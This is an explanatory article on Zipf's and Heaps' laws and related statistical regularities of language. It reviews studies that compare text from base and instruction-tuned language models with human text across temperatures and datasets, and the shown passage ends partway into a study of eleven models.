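# Statistical laws of language as tests of text from generative models

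## What are the statistical laws of language?

Statistical laws of language are regularities in how words recur in texts. They concern the counts and positions of words rather than grammar or meaning. They describe how much more often common words occur than rare ones, how quickly new words appear as a text goes on, whether the occurrences of a word cluster together, and how far apart two parts of a text can be and still depend on each other. A French stenographer described the best known of these laws early in the twentieth century. Linguists and later physicists found it and related laws in so many texts and languages that researchers now use them to test whether text from language models has the same statistical properties as text written by people.

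### Running words, distinct words and tokens

Each of these laws starts from a count of words. The count can include every occurrence (running words) or only distinct words, which linguists call types. "The cat saw the dog" has five running words but four types, because "the" occurs twice. Counts also depend on choices such as whether "They" and "they" are the same word and whether a comma is a word. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, considers the regularities fairly robust to such choices.

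A token is a unit in a language model's vocabulary, either a whole word or a piece of one. Older work on the laws uses "token" for each occurrence of a word in a text, which causes a lot of confusion. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Words and Tokens*, try to reserve the term for the model's units.

### Zipf's law

Take a long text, count each distinct word, and sort the words from most to least frequent. The most frequent word has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Zipf's law relates the frequency f of a word to its rank r:

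f(r) ∝ r^(−α)

The Zipf exponent α is near 1 in human text. If it is exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the third a third as often. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, the points lie along a straight line with slope −α, and for a long time people checked the law simply by looking for that line.

A small example shows how uneven word frequencies are. Suppose a text has 10,000 running words and 2,000 distinct words, with α = 1. If the most common word occurs C times, the counts are C, C/2, C/3 and so on down to C/2,000. These add up to 10,000, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,000 is about 8.18, so C is about 1,220. The top three words occur about 1,220, 610 and 410 times, and the hundredth about 12 times. The 33 most common words make up half the text. Beyond about rank 1,220, the formula gives counts below one, which is impossible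 for a word in the text. A real curve breaks into steps at that end, with a great many words occurring only once.

The stenographer was Jean-Baptiste Estoup, general secretary of the Institut Sténographique de France. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) credits him as perhaps the first to observe the pattern, in his book *Gammes sténographiques*. The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf later acknowledged Estoup's observation, and his own extensive counts over the following decades made the law famous.

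Real texts depart from the simple formula at both ends of the ranking. At the top, the most common words usually occur somewhat less often than a straight line would require. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot therefore added a constant c to the rank:

f(r) ∝ (r + c)^(−α)

With α = 1 and c = 2, the first word occurs only a third more often than the second; without c, it would occur twice as often. By rank 100, c makes almost no difference. In *Complex systems approach to natural language*, Stanisz, Drożdż and Kwapień (2024) found that roughly the first five or ten ranks need this correction, and that much of the need comes from leaving out punctuation. Commas and full stops are as frequent as the most common words. When they were counted as words, c fell close to zero in Polish and Russian but remained significant in English and German.

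The departure at the rare end has a mathematical reason. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit as one adds terms, but the top word keeps about the same share of the text however large the collection becomes. A curve with α = 1 throughout would therefore eventually add up to more than the whole text. As Altmann explains, the curve has to fall faster than 1/r somewhere if the vocabulary can grow without end. In very large collections, α stays near 1 for the first few thousand ranks and is larger after that, so its value depends on which ranks one fits. Tria and colleagues measured about 2.25 for the rare words of the Gutenberg corpus, a large collection of digitised books. A common explanation, which Stanisz and colleagues report, is that a language has a core vocabulary of a few thousand words that everybody uses and a much larger stock of words tied to particular topics.

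### Heaps' law

Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct words V grows as one reads further into a text, or as one adds texts to a collection. After n running words,

V(n) = k n^β

where k is a constant and the Heaps exponent β lies between 0 and 1. Gustav Herdan found the relation in linguistics in 1960, and Harold Stanley Heaps formulated it in 1978 for information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. Heaps was interested in how many new keywords each further batch of documents brings in, and a β below 1 means diminishing returns.

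With β = 0.6, doubling the length of a text multiplies its vocabulary by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The text in the earlier example would grow from 2,000 distinct words at 10,000 running words to about 3,030 at 20,000. Its second half would add about 1,030 new words, roughly half as many as the first.

The normal range for β is less settled than the one for α. Jurafsky and Martin cite values from 0.44 to 0.56 "or even higher", and note that the value varies with genre and with the size of the collection. Altmann compared ten English novels and the whole of Wikipedia, and found that a line with β = 0.78 described the data reasonably well. Part of the spread arises because almost every word at the start of a text is new, so the vocabulary grows nearly in proportion to the length (β close to 1). Growth slows later, so short texts give high values.

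Vocabulary size also depends on genre. By Jurafsky and Martin's rough counts, Shakespeare's works have about 31,000 distinct words in 884,000 running words, while a collection of telephone conversations nearly three times as long has only about 20,000. So a low vocabulary count in a model's output means little without a count from human text of the same genre and length.

Stanisz and colleagues write that vocabulary growth keeps slowing in very long texts, as the supply of common words not yet used runs out. Altmann points to collections of more than a hundred billion running words in which the vocabulary shows no sign of levelling off. These findings are compatible, since growth can slow without stopping. Names and technical terms seem to supply new words indefinitely, while grammatical words like "of" and "the" run out early.

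### How the two laws are connected

Heaps' law follows from Zipf's law if each word in a text is drawn independently from a fixed Zipf distribution. Under that assumption, one measurement would be enough for both laws.

Tria and colleagues give the derivation. For α above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, the frequencies sum to 1 if f(r) is approximately (α − 1) r^(−α). Suppose that n draws have produced V distinct words. The rarest of them has a rank of about V and has turned up about once, so its frequency is about 1/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives

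(α − 1) V^(−α) ≈ 1/n

and hence V ∝ n^(1/α). Under independent sampling, then, β = 1/α. A steeper Zipf curve means fewer rare words to find and a vocabulary that grows more slowly. If α is exactly 1, the same argument gives V growing as n divided by its logarithm, which is nearly proportional to n. Below 1 the growth is fully proportional and β = 1.

The Gutenberg books fit this relation well. Their tail exponent is 2.25, so the expected β is 1/2.25, or 0.44, which is the value Tria and colleagues measured. The formula requires the α of the tail because that is where new words come from. The example text above had α = 1 and β = 0.6, a pair that independent draws from a single unbroken power law could not give in the long run. Such pairs can still occur in practice because the α that people usually quote describes the common words. The relation also holds only for very long sequences. Short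 ones deviate from it systematically, most of all when α is close to 1.

A deeper problem is the assumption that words are drawn independently. Altmann and Gerlach (2015) give a counterexample in *Statistical laws in linguistics*. Suppose a text uses every word of its vocabulary once before repeating any. Its overall word frequencies can follow Zipf's law, but its vocabulary stops growing after the opening, which violates Heaps' law. Nobody writes that way, but people do write about one topic at a time. In *Moby Dick*, the running frequency of "whale" goes far outside the range that independent draws would allow.

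Topics also affect vocabulary size. If words were independent draws, the number of distinct words would vary only a little among texts of similar length, with a spread that grows as the square root of the average. Across Wikipedia articles, Altmann and Gerlach found that the spread grows roughly in proportion to the average, which they attribute to topics bringing in or excluding whole groups of words together. So the formula β = 1/α can get the average right while badly underestimating how much vocabulary size varies between real texts. It also means that Zipf's and Heaps' laws are related but not interchangeable as tests of a model, because a text can pass one and fail the other.

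### Laws that depend on the order of words

Zipf's law does not depend on word order. Randomly shuffling the words of a book changes neither their counts nor their ranks, so α stays the same even though the text becomes unreadable. Heaps' law depends on order in principle, as the counterexample shows, but an ordinary text still follows it after shuffling. Two further laws describe patterns in word order, which shuffling destroys.

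Taylor's law, in the form most useful here, concerns how unevenly a word is spread over a text. One cuts the text into segments of equal length, counts each word in every segment, and looks at how the spread of those counts grows with their mean; the Taylor exponent ζ is 0.5 if words fall independently and larger if they cluster. (The same name also covers the relation between the spread and the average of vocabulary size in the Wikipedia comparison above, which is a different measurement.)

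Long-range correlation is a statistical dependence between distant parts of a text that weakens slowly, as a power of the distance between them. The decay is so slow that there is no particular distance at which a passage's influence ends.

Researchers use shuffled text as a baseline for both laws. Shuffling keeps the original's word frequencies but removes its word order, so any difference between the two texts must come from how the writer arranged the words.

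### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

Language models use tokens instead of words partly because of Heaps' law. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, no list of words is ever complete, so a model restricted to a word list would constantly encounter words outside the list. Tokens can be pieces of words, which a model can combine into words that were not in its training data. A fixed set of tokens therefore does not limit the number of distinct words in a model's output. Because tokens and words are different units, a text's Zipf curve for tokens also differs from its Zipf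 curve for words.

The probabilities come from scores. For each token i in its vocabulary the model computes a number u(i), and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature, written T, enters as a divisor of the scores:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Below 1 the gaps between scores widen and the likely tokens gain at the expense of the rest; above 1 the gaps shrink and the choice becomes more even. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an imaginary vocabulary of four words, any of which might follow "So long and thanks for".

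| Next word | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. If the candidates at one point in a text followed a Zipf curve with exponent α, sampling would change their exponent to α/T. The frequencies in a whole text average over thousands of such points, each with different candidates, so this calculation does not give the text's Zipf exponent. It does give a reason to expect temperature to matter for these laws.

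In practice, people often sample at a temperature other than 1. Always choosing the most likely token produces generic, repetitive text. According to Jurafsky and Martin, sampling at the model's own probabilities produces strange sentences, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many of them that one is chosen fairly often.

Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. This produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, note that people have put such models to many uses with only a simple prompt, but that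 a model trained only to predict the next word has limits.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it, still by next-token prediction, on examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect pairs of responses in which a rater, usually a person, has marked the better one, and use reinforcement learning or a related method to train the model to produce the preferred kind. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. A model trained this way is called an instruction-tuned model.

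### The idea of the test

The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts each token, and it has no term for word ranks, vocabulary growth or clustering. But the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If a model had all of these probabilities exactly right, sampling from it at temperature 1 would be the same as drawing texts from the source of its training data, and the samples would show the same Zipf curve, vocabulary growth and long-range correlation. A model that has learned the distribution of human text should therefore reproduce these regularities even though no one trained it to match them, and if it doesn't, some part of the distribution it learned is wrong.

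Such failures are especially worth looking for over long stretches of text, because small errors can build up as a model generates. During pretraining the model always predicts from genuine text, but when it generates, it has only the prompt and its own earlier output to go on. A reader may not notice the errors, because these laws mostly operate on scales much larger or smaller than a sentence. Altmann and Gerlach remark that a sufficiently stubborn author could break any chosen law in an understandable text of any length.

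Text with the right statistics can also be nonsense, especially if the test is Zipf's law, since random typing on a keyboard produces a similar curve. Strictly, the argument applies only to a base model at temperature 1. A user who sets any other temperature deliberately changes the distribution. Developers train instruction-tuned models to favour some ways of writing over others, so the output of these models may drift from human statistics even if pretraining captured them perfectly.

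## Do texts from AI assistants follow Zipf's and Heaps' laws?

Text from instruction-tuned models roughly follows both laws. Like human text, it has a few very common words, a long tail of rare ones, and a vocabulary that grows more slowly as the text gets longer. Researchers disagree about the exponents. Some find that word frequency falls more steeply with rank in model text than in human text, and others find that it falls less steeply. One pair of researchers found a steeper fall in one collection of essays and a shallower fall in another.

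Much of the conflict arises because the reported exponents describe different sets of words, and because some come from single texts and others from thousands of texts combined.

### An early result on base models

Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan (2023) say their paper, *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora*, is the first study of Heaps' law in text from large language models. The GPT-Neo models are a useful contrast to assistants because they are small base models. The researchers took 500,000 abstracts from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers, gave each model the first five words of every abstract, and let it continue to about the original length. They then fitted a straight line to log vocabulary size against log text length.

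The human abstracts had a Heaps exponent of 0.638, while the models, from smallest to largest, had exponents of 0.792, 0.732 and 0.723. All the models therefore produced new words too quickly, but the larger ones came closer to the human rate. The smallest model used about 1.8 million distinct words in 64 million running words, while the human authors used about 0.8 million in 72 million. Nearly 1.5 million of the model's words occurred only once, and many of these were not recognisable words, so its high exponent came largely from errors. Studies of text from assistants usually find the opposite, a shortage of rare words.

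### Common words and rare words

The most detailed comparison comes from research on search engines. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, used nine datasets. For eight, they had Llama 3 8B Instruct rewrite every human-written document while keeping its meaning. The ninth, HC3, contains about 24,000 questions with answers from both people and ChatGPT.

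They counted the words in each collection and fitted two Zipf exponents, one to the 2,000 most common words and one to all the rarer ones.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Common words: human | Common words: model | Rare words: human | Rare words: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE | forum | 1.064 | 0.952 | 1.648 | 1.851 |
| FiQA-2018 | forum | 1.073 | 0.977 | 1.747 | 1.905 |
| MS MARCO | web | 0.887 | 0.845 | 1.653 | 1.772 |
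| NQ | web/wiki | 0.866 | 0.828 | 1.490 | 1.549 |
| HotpotQA | web/wiki | 0.921 | 0.896 | 1.423 | 1.479 |
| FEVER | web/wiki | 0.908 | 0.889 | 1.453 | 1.497 |
| Climate-FEVER | web/wiki | 0.904 | 0.888 | 1.425 | 1.480 |
| SCIDOCS | scientific papers | 0.885 | 0.887 | 1.727 | 1.793 |
| HC3 | answers to questions | 1.022 | 1.014 | 1.700 | 1.789 |

The model's curve is flatter than the human one among common words in eight of the nine datasets, and steeper among rare words in all nine. In the fits for ANTIQUE, where the gap is largest, the top word is about 3,300 times as frequent as the 2,000th in the human posts and about 1,400 times as frequent in the rewritten ones. From rank 2,000 to rank 20,000, frequency falls by a factor of about 44 in the human posts and 71 in the rewritten ones.

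A preference for words of middling frequency can produce both effects. Huang and colleagues found that the models often replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", and that they used fewer specialised words such as "catalyzes". Replacing very common words with somewhat less common ones flattens the top of the curve, and using fewer specialised words thins out the bottom.

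Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gave the same pattern on the three datasets where Huang and colleagues tried them, including the small reversal among common words in scientific papers. But the gaps between human and model text are modest. The largest is 0.11, while the human exponents for common words range from 0.87 to 1.07 across datasets. The two forum datasets have the highest human exponents and the largest drops after rewriting. More formal human texts have flatter curves for common words, so part of the effect may come from the model turning casual posts into formal prose.

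Huang and colleagues instead attribute the flatter top to preference training, which they think favours clear and explicit text, and the steeper tail to the difficulty of learning rare words. But they compared only instruction-tuned models. Without a base model, their comparison can't show how much of either effect came from post-training.

A single exponent for the whole curve hides this pattern. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, also analysed HC3. They used maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable, and got 1.741 for ChatGPT and 1.681 for people. Both values are close to the rare-word exponents in the table. They suggest that ChatGPT's curve is steeper than the human one, although the other study found it slightly flatter for common words.

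Bentley and colleagues also fitted Heaps' law to HC3, using repeated random samples of 100 to 1,000 answers. The exponents were 0.522 for ChatGPT and 0.539 for people, so ChatGPT's vocabulary grew a little more slowly, as expected with a thinner tail.

### Two sets of essays with opposite results

Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii (2025), in *Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts*, compared two sets of student essays with essays written by models. For the first set, 800 students answered one prompt about the effects of computers on people. Nous-Hermes-Llama2, an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, answered the same prompt 800 times at temperature 0.7. The second set had 1,000 student essays on many subjects, and for each one ChatGPT wrote an essay from a prompt derived from the student's essay.

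They counted words and used least squares to fit Mandelbrot's version of Zipf's law, which adds a constant c to the rank. Least squares mostly reduces errors for the most frequent words, so they fitted separate power laws to the rare ones.

| Essays | α, common words | c | α, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, students | 1.235 | 7.55 | 1.59 |
| One prompt, Nous-Hermes-Llama2 | 1.035 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
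| Separate prompts, students | 1.085 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Separate prompts, ChatGPT | 1.403 | 2.57 | 1.5 |

The single-prompt essays show an extreme form of the pattern in the nine datasets, with a flatter start and a much steeper tail. In the other set, ChatGPT's essays have a steeper start, and the tails have the same exponent.

One has to be careful with the α values for common words, because α and c work together. On a log-log plot, the slope of Mandelbrot's formula at rank r is

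−α r / (r + c)

so a larger c flattens the curve at the top even if α is high. For the single-prompt essays, the slope at rank 10 comes to about −0.70 for the students and −0.73 for the model. At rank 100 it is −1.15 for the students and −0.99 for the model. Which text is steeper therefore depends on the rank, even within one fitted curve. With separate prompts, ChatGPT's curve is steeper at both rank 10 and rank 50. But this second fit only follows ChatGPT's data for about the first 60 words, most of which are likely to be grammatical words. It says little about the rest of the 2,000 words that Huang and colleagues treat as common.

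The prompts probably explain much of the difference in the tails. A model that answers one question 800 times has little reason to use new words, while 1,000 separate prompts each bring in words for their own topic. In the single-prompt essays, words outside the 1,000 most common made up 4.4 per cent of the average model essay and 10.4 per cent of the average student essay. With separate prompts, the figures were 29.0 and 30.4 per cent. But the two sets also used different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the model.

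Spelling mistakes also make the human tail look richer, because every misspelling counts as a new distinct word, usually one that occurs once. In one student essay, 57.6 per cent of the words were outside the top 1,000, mostly because of spelling mistakes that make it almost unreadable. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii checked 20 randomly chosen student essays and found mistakes in all of them, although in 17 the rate was at most 4 per cent. They conclude that errors contribute to the difference but are not decisive.

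They also tried to identify the model essays automatically. A classifier that used only the share of rare words was right 83.5 per cent of the time on the single-prompt essays, but only 51.3 per cent on the other set, which is close to chance. Adding the proportion of words that occur only once and the frequencies of "the", "and", "you" and "are" raised accuracy to 98.5 and 86.2 per cent respectively. In the single-prompt set, "you" received by far the most weight, which reflects how students write letters to a newspaper and has little to do with Zipf's law.

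### Single texts and pooled texts

For most of these exponents, the researchers pooled the human texts and the model texts separately before counting. Measurements on individual texts give quite different results. Huang and colleagues calculated the ratio of distinct words to total words in each document and found it higher, on average, in the models' versions.

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, includes MTLD, which is roughly the average number of consecutive words before the ratio of distinct words to total words falls below a set threshold. Higher scores mean more variety. Every model scored above the human texts in every domain, in all 72 pairings. Email offers the fairest comparison because the human and model messages had similar lengths. The human emails scored 101.5, while the models ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5).

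Length can easily distort such comparisons because, by Heaps' law, the ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a text gets longer. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares 13 models and finds that older models with short answers mostly have the highest ratios and the smallest vocabularies, while newer, wordier models show the reverse. Some of Llama 3's rewritten documents were shorter than the originals (in FiQA, 106 words on average instead of 133), which would raise their ratios. But in ANTIQUE the rewrites and originals were almost equally long, at 41 and 40 words, and the model's ratio was still higher.

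Texts can be more varied individually but less varied as a pool. Two texts with 150 distinct words each have 240 distinct words between them if they share 60, but only 160 if they share 140. A model can therefore have high within-text diversity, with little repetition inside each answer, and still have low across-text diversity because it uses the same words in answer after answer.

A word-fluency experiment isolates this second kind of diversity. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) used lists from 106 people who had each named as many words beginning with F as they could in a minute. They asked each model to play each person in turn, giving it the person's age, education and number of correct answers. Each request was separate, so the model had no record of its earlier lists. A correct list contains no repeats, so people and models can differ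 in diversity only between lists.

In about 1,790 answers, the people produced 476 distinct words, and the most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226. Qiu and colleagues fitted a straight line to log frequency against log rank for the pooled answers. The exponent was 0.89 for people and between 1.19 and 1.53 for 11 model configurations, among them GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They left out the least varied configurations, those with fewer than 100 distinct words. The answers are lists without grammatical words rather than running text, so the exponents are not comparable with those for essays or web pages.

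The prompt also affects how much the pool narrows. In *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems*, Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct and the older base model GPT-2 prompts made of randomly chosen words. Within each comparison, the prompts were equally long but varied in how many distinct words they contained. The number of distinct words in the output rose roughly linearly with the number in the prompt. The effect may be weaker with normal prompts, but it suggests that when a model rewrites a human document, the document's varied vocabulary helps the model vary its own. The pool would probably be narrower when the model has to find its own words for the same short request many times.

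Everyday use of assistants is often closer to rewriting than to writing from scratch. Bentley and colleagues examined abstracts posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2010 and 2025, which increasingly mix human and model writing. They treat dashes and words like "crucial" and "showcase" as signs of model use, and these became much more frequent after early 2023. Over the same period, vocabulary size and the Heaps exponent rose slightly faster than before, while the Zipf exponent changed little. The vocabulary showed no sign of shrinking, perhaps because each abstract still describes somebody's own research. The study was observational, however, and new research topics could also have added words.

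Heaps exponents differ more between genres than between ChatGPT and people. Mazzolini and colleagues measured exponents of 0.54 for books and 0.74 for Wikipedia articles, both largely human text, while the gap between ChatGPT and people in HC3 was 0.017.

### Sequences of words

One can also rank sequences of words, such as "one of the most", by how often they occur. According to *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018), Zipf's law generally holds for them too, with smaller exponents than for single words. The exponents are smaller because most long sequences occur only once, so the curve is nearly flat over most of its length. A steeper curve for long sequences means the text relies more on stock phrases.

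Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared sequences of one to four words in two pairs of texts. The first pair was *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir that ChatGPT generated and Forrest Xiao prompted and assembled, and an equally long opening section of *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American memoir. Each has about 31,000 running words. The second pair was a human and a model corpus of eight million running words each. Several models produced the latter, but Massaro doesn't name them. He fitted straight lines to log frequency against log rank, with these exponents:

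| Text | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1.016 | 0.428 | 0.137 | 0.034 |
| ChatGPT memoir | 1.291 | 0.770 | 0.496 | 0.354 |
| Human corpus | 1.592 | 0.776 | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| Model corpus | 1.970 | 0.965 | 0.575 | 0.376 |

The model text is steeper in every column. For single words, this need not contradict the flatter curves that Huang and colleagues found, because a straight line through all ranks mostly describes rare words. The human corpus has 122,758 distinct words, so the top 2,000 make up less than 2 per cent of the points on the plot. If each point counts equally, as in ordinary regression, the common words hardly affect the slope. In that case, Massaro's result for single words agrees with the steeper tails in all nine retrieval datasets. His single-word result also depends on the formula. When he fitted Mandelbrot's version to the same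 two corpora, the exponents were 0.35 for the human text and 0.34 for the model text.

Massaro writes that the gap between the exponents widens for longer sequences. In the large corpora, their ratio does rise, from 1.2 for single words to 2.1 for four-word sequences, but their difference falls from 0.38 for single words to about 0.19 for all the longer sequences. Both comparisons are defensible, since all the exponents shrink as sequences get longer.

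The raw counts are easier to interpret. In the human corpus, 89 per cent of the four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 69 per cent in the model corpus. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human corpus and 2,787 times in the model corpus. This suggests that the model corpus relies more on stock phrases, although a small set of prompts could have the same effect. The two memoirs are weaker evidence. "As an AI" occurs 110 times in ChatGPT's, largely because of the book's premise, and the other is the work of a single writer, Henry Adams.

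### Slope and vocabulary size

The steepness of a Zipf curve is not a reliable sign of how rich a vocabulary is. In the word-fluency experiment, the models had steeper curves and fewer distinct words. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), a study of repeated generations of models and their output, found that the curve flattened as the vocabulary shrank. Over ten generations of LLaMA-2, the Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and the number of distinct words fell from 28,412 to 14,209.

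The slope of a Zipf curve depends only on the relative frequencies of words, so losing rare words can make it steeper or flatter. It gets steeper if the most common words take their place, and flatter if the remaining words share the text more evenly. The flatter top in Huang and colleagues' datasets therefore isn't enough to show that the models used a richer vocabulary. Counting distinct words in samples of equal length measures vocabulary more directly. In Massaro's large corpora, the count was 122,758 for people and 46,260 for models.

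### One curve for all models?

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, make the broader claim that the outputs of different models share one Mandelbrot form. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model continued 100 short passages of news, biomedical text, legal text, computer code and social media at temperature 0.7. The researchers split all the outputs into tokens with Llama 3.1's tokenizer and fitted the curves by maximum likelihood.

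Mandelbrot's formula fit better than the simpler Zipf formula in 35 of 36 comparisons. Over all five kinds of text together, α ranged only from 0.95 to 1.03, and c from 1.63 to 3.69. The kind of text mattered more than the model. For example, GPT-5.1's news was more like Qwen's news than like GPT-5.1's code.

A shared form is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem, because human text has the same form. The authors also cite a theorem by which any large ranked sample of independent draws follows it approximately over a limited range of ranks. They argue that the theorem doesn't explain a good fit over the whole range with similar parameters for every model. But tokens are a poor unit for finding a thin tail, because tokenizers can split a rare word into pieces that are common elsewhere. The laws may also fail at other settings. Mikhaylovskiy, in *Zipf’s and Heaps’ Laws for Tokens and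 LLM-generated Texts*, found that they hold only within a narrow range of temperatures that differs between models.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also propose using the small differences in c to identify which model wrote a text. Their estimates of c vary little when they resample the same outputs. But c changes so much with the kind of text that such a test would need samples with the same mix of subjects.

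### Which models the results cover

The comparisons of running text with matched human text mostly involve older or smaller models: early ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at seven or eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 7B and Nous-Hermes-Llama2. Newer models appear only in other measurements, such as the word lists (GPT-5.2), the token counts (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the diversity scores (Grok 4.5). No Zipf or Heaps fit seems to have appeared yet for models released in late 2026.

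Newer models may not have closed the gap. In the word-fluency experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 226 distinct words, while the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced only 110. GPT-5.2 produced more distinct words at higher reasoning effort, 158 instead of 139, but that is still about a third of the human total.

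## How do temperature and post-training change the fit to Zipf's and Heaps' laws?

Most base models fit the two laws best at a temperature near 1, the setting that leaves their probabilities unchanged. At low temperatures their text becomes repetitive and the vocabulary stops growing, and at high temperatures the text turns into gibberish. Instruction-tuned models usually need a higher temperature than the base models they came from, and some fit less well even at their best setting.

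Nous-Hermes-Llama2 wrote its student essays at a temperature of 0.7, and the six models that seemed to share one Mandelbrot curve also ran at 0.7. All of these models are instruction-tuned, so their best temperature may well be above 1, and part of what the researchers measured when comparing them with human text may come from the temperature they chose.

### Early experiments

The first detailed experiment used an LSTM, a kind of neural network common in language modelling before transformers. Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, trained one on eighteen works by Charles Dickens, about 24 million characters. They had it write text one character at a time at temperatures from 0.1 to 3.0, then counted the words in each output.

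The generated text's Zipf curve was steeper than Dickens's at low temperatures and flatter at high ones. Its Zipf and Heaps exponents both matched his at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9. Its entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was closest to the original's at about 0.9, and an overall measure of distance from Dickens was smallest near 1.

A perfect model would match its training text at a temperature of exactly 1. An optimum slightly below 1 suggests that this network gave unlikely characters too much probability, which a lower temperature partly corrected. The match was only statistical, and at 0.9 the network still wrote sentences that made little sense, such as "And so the position and paper escaped you by the Major".

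Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared several ways of choosing tokens from GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters. The model continued the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They varied the temperature and tried beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and outputs the most probable one. They also tried two methods that exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen value p.

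| Source of the text | Zipf exponent | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.93 | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Always the likeliest token | 1.00 | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search | 0.94 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.93 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-k (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 1.00 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

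A passage counts as a loop if it ends with at least three consecutive copies of the same phrase. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it is higher when the model assigns the text lower probability.

The Zipf exponent hardly changes across these decoding settings. With beam search, it differs from the human value by only 0.01, although more than a quarter of the passages end in a loop. At temperature 1, it equals the human value, although the generated text has much higher perplexity under the model than human text does, and the researchers judged it incoherent. One likely reason is that the passages are short and numerous. If each one repeats a different phrase, the pooled counts can still look normal. In a single long text, there are no other passages to offset the effect of a repeated phrase on the counts.

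Holtzman and colleagues also found that each time GPT-2 repeats a phrase, the probability that it will repeat the phrase again goes up, which makes the loops hard to leave. This was true of nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones. A low temperature strengthens the effect because it takes probability away from the unlikely tokens that could break the loop.

### Eleven models at many temperatures

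Mikhaylovskiy, who found that the laws hold only in a narrow range of temperatures, used much longer texts. He tested eleven models with downloadable weights, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version: four Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models, two Granite models from IBM, and Mixtral 8x7B. They range from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Mixtral and the Granite models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for each token.

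Each model generated 40 to 50 texts of at least 24,000 tokens at each temperature. Temperatures rose in steps of 0.1 from 0.4 to 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the model. Neither top-k nor nucleus sampling was used, so temperature was the only setting that changed the probabilities.

He counted tokens because gibberish has no clear words, and he used the same tokenizer for all the texts. He checked that tokens follow the laws by measuring seven literary and philosophical books, six in five languages each and *Moby-Dick* in four. The average Zipf exponent was 0.98 for words and 1.01 for tokens. The average Heaps exponent was 0.86 for words and 0.80 for tokens, and the token curve levelled off sooner.

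Most of the generated texts did not follow Heaps' law well enough for an exponent to mean anything. At low temperatures, a text would soon start repeating itself and new tokens would stop appearing. At somewhat higher temperatures, growth sometimes started again and then stopped again. So he replaced the exponent with a simpler number:

R = (distinct tokens that first appear in the second half) / (distinct tokens that first appear in the first half)

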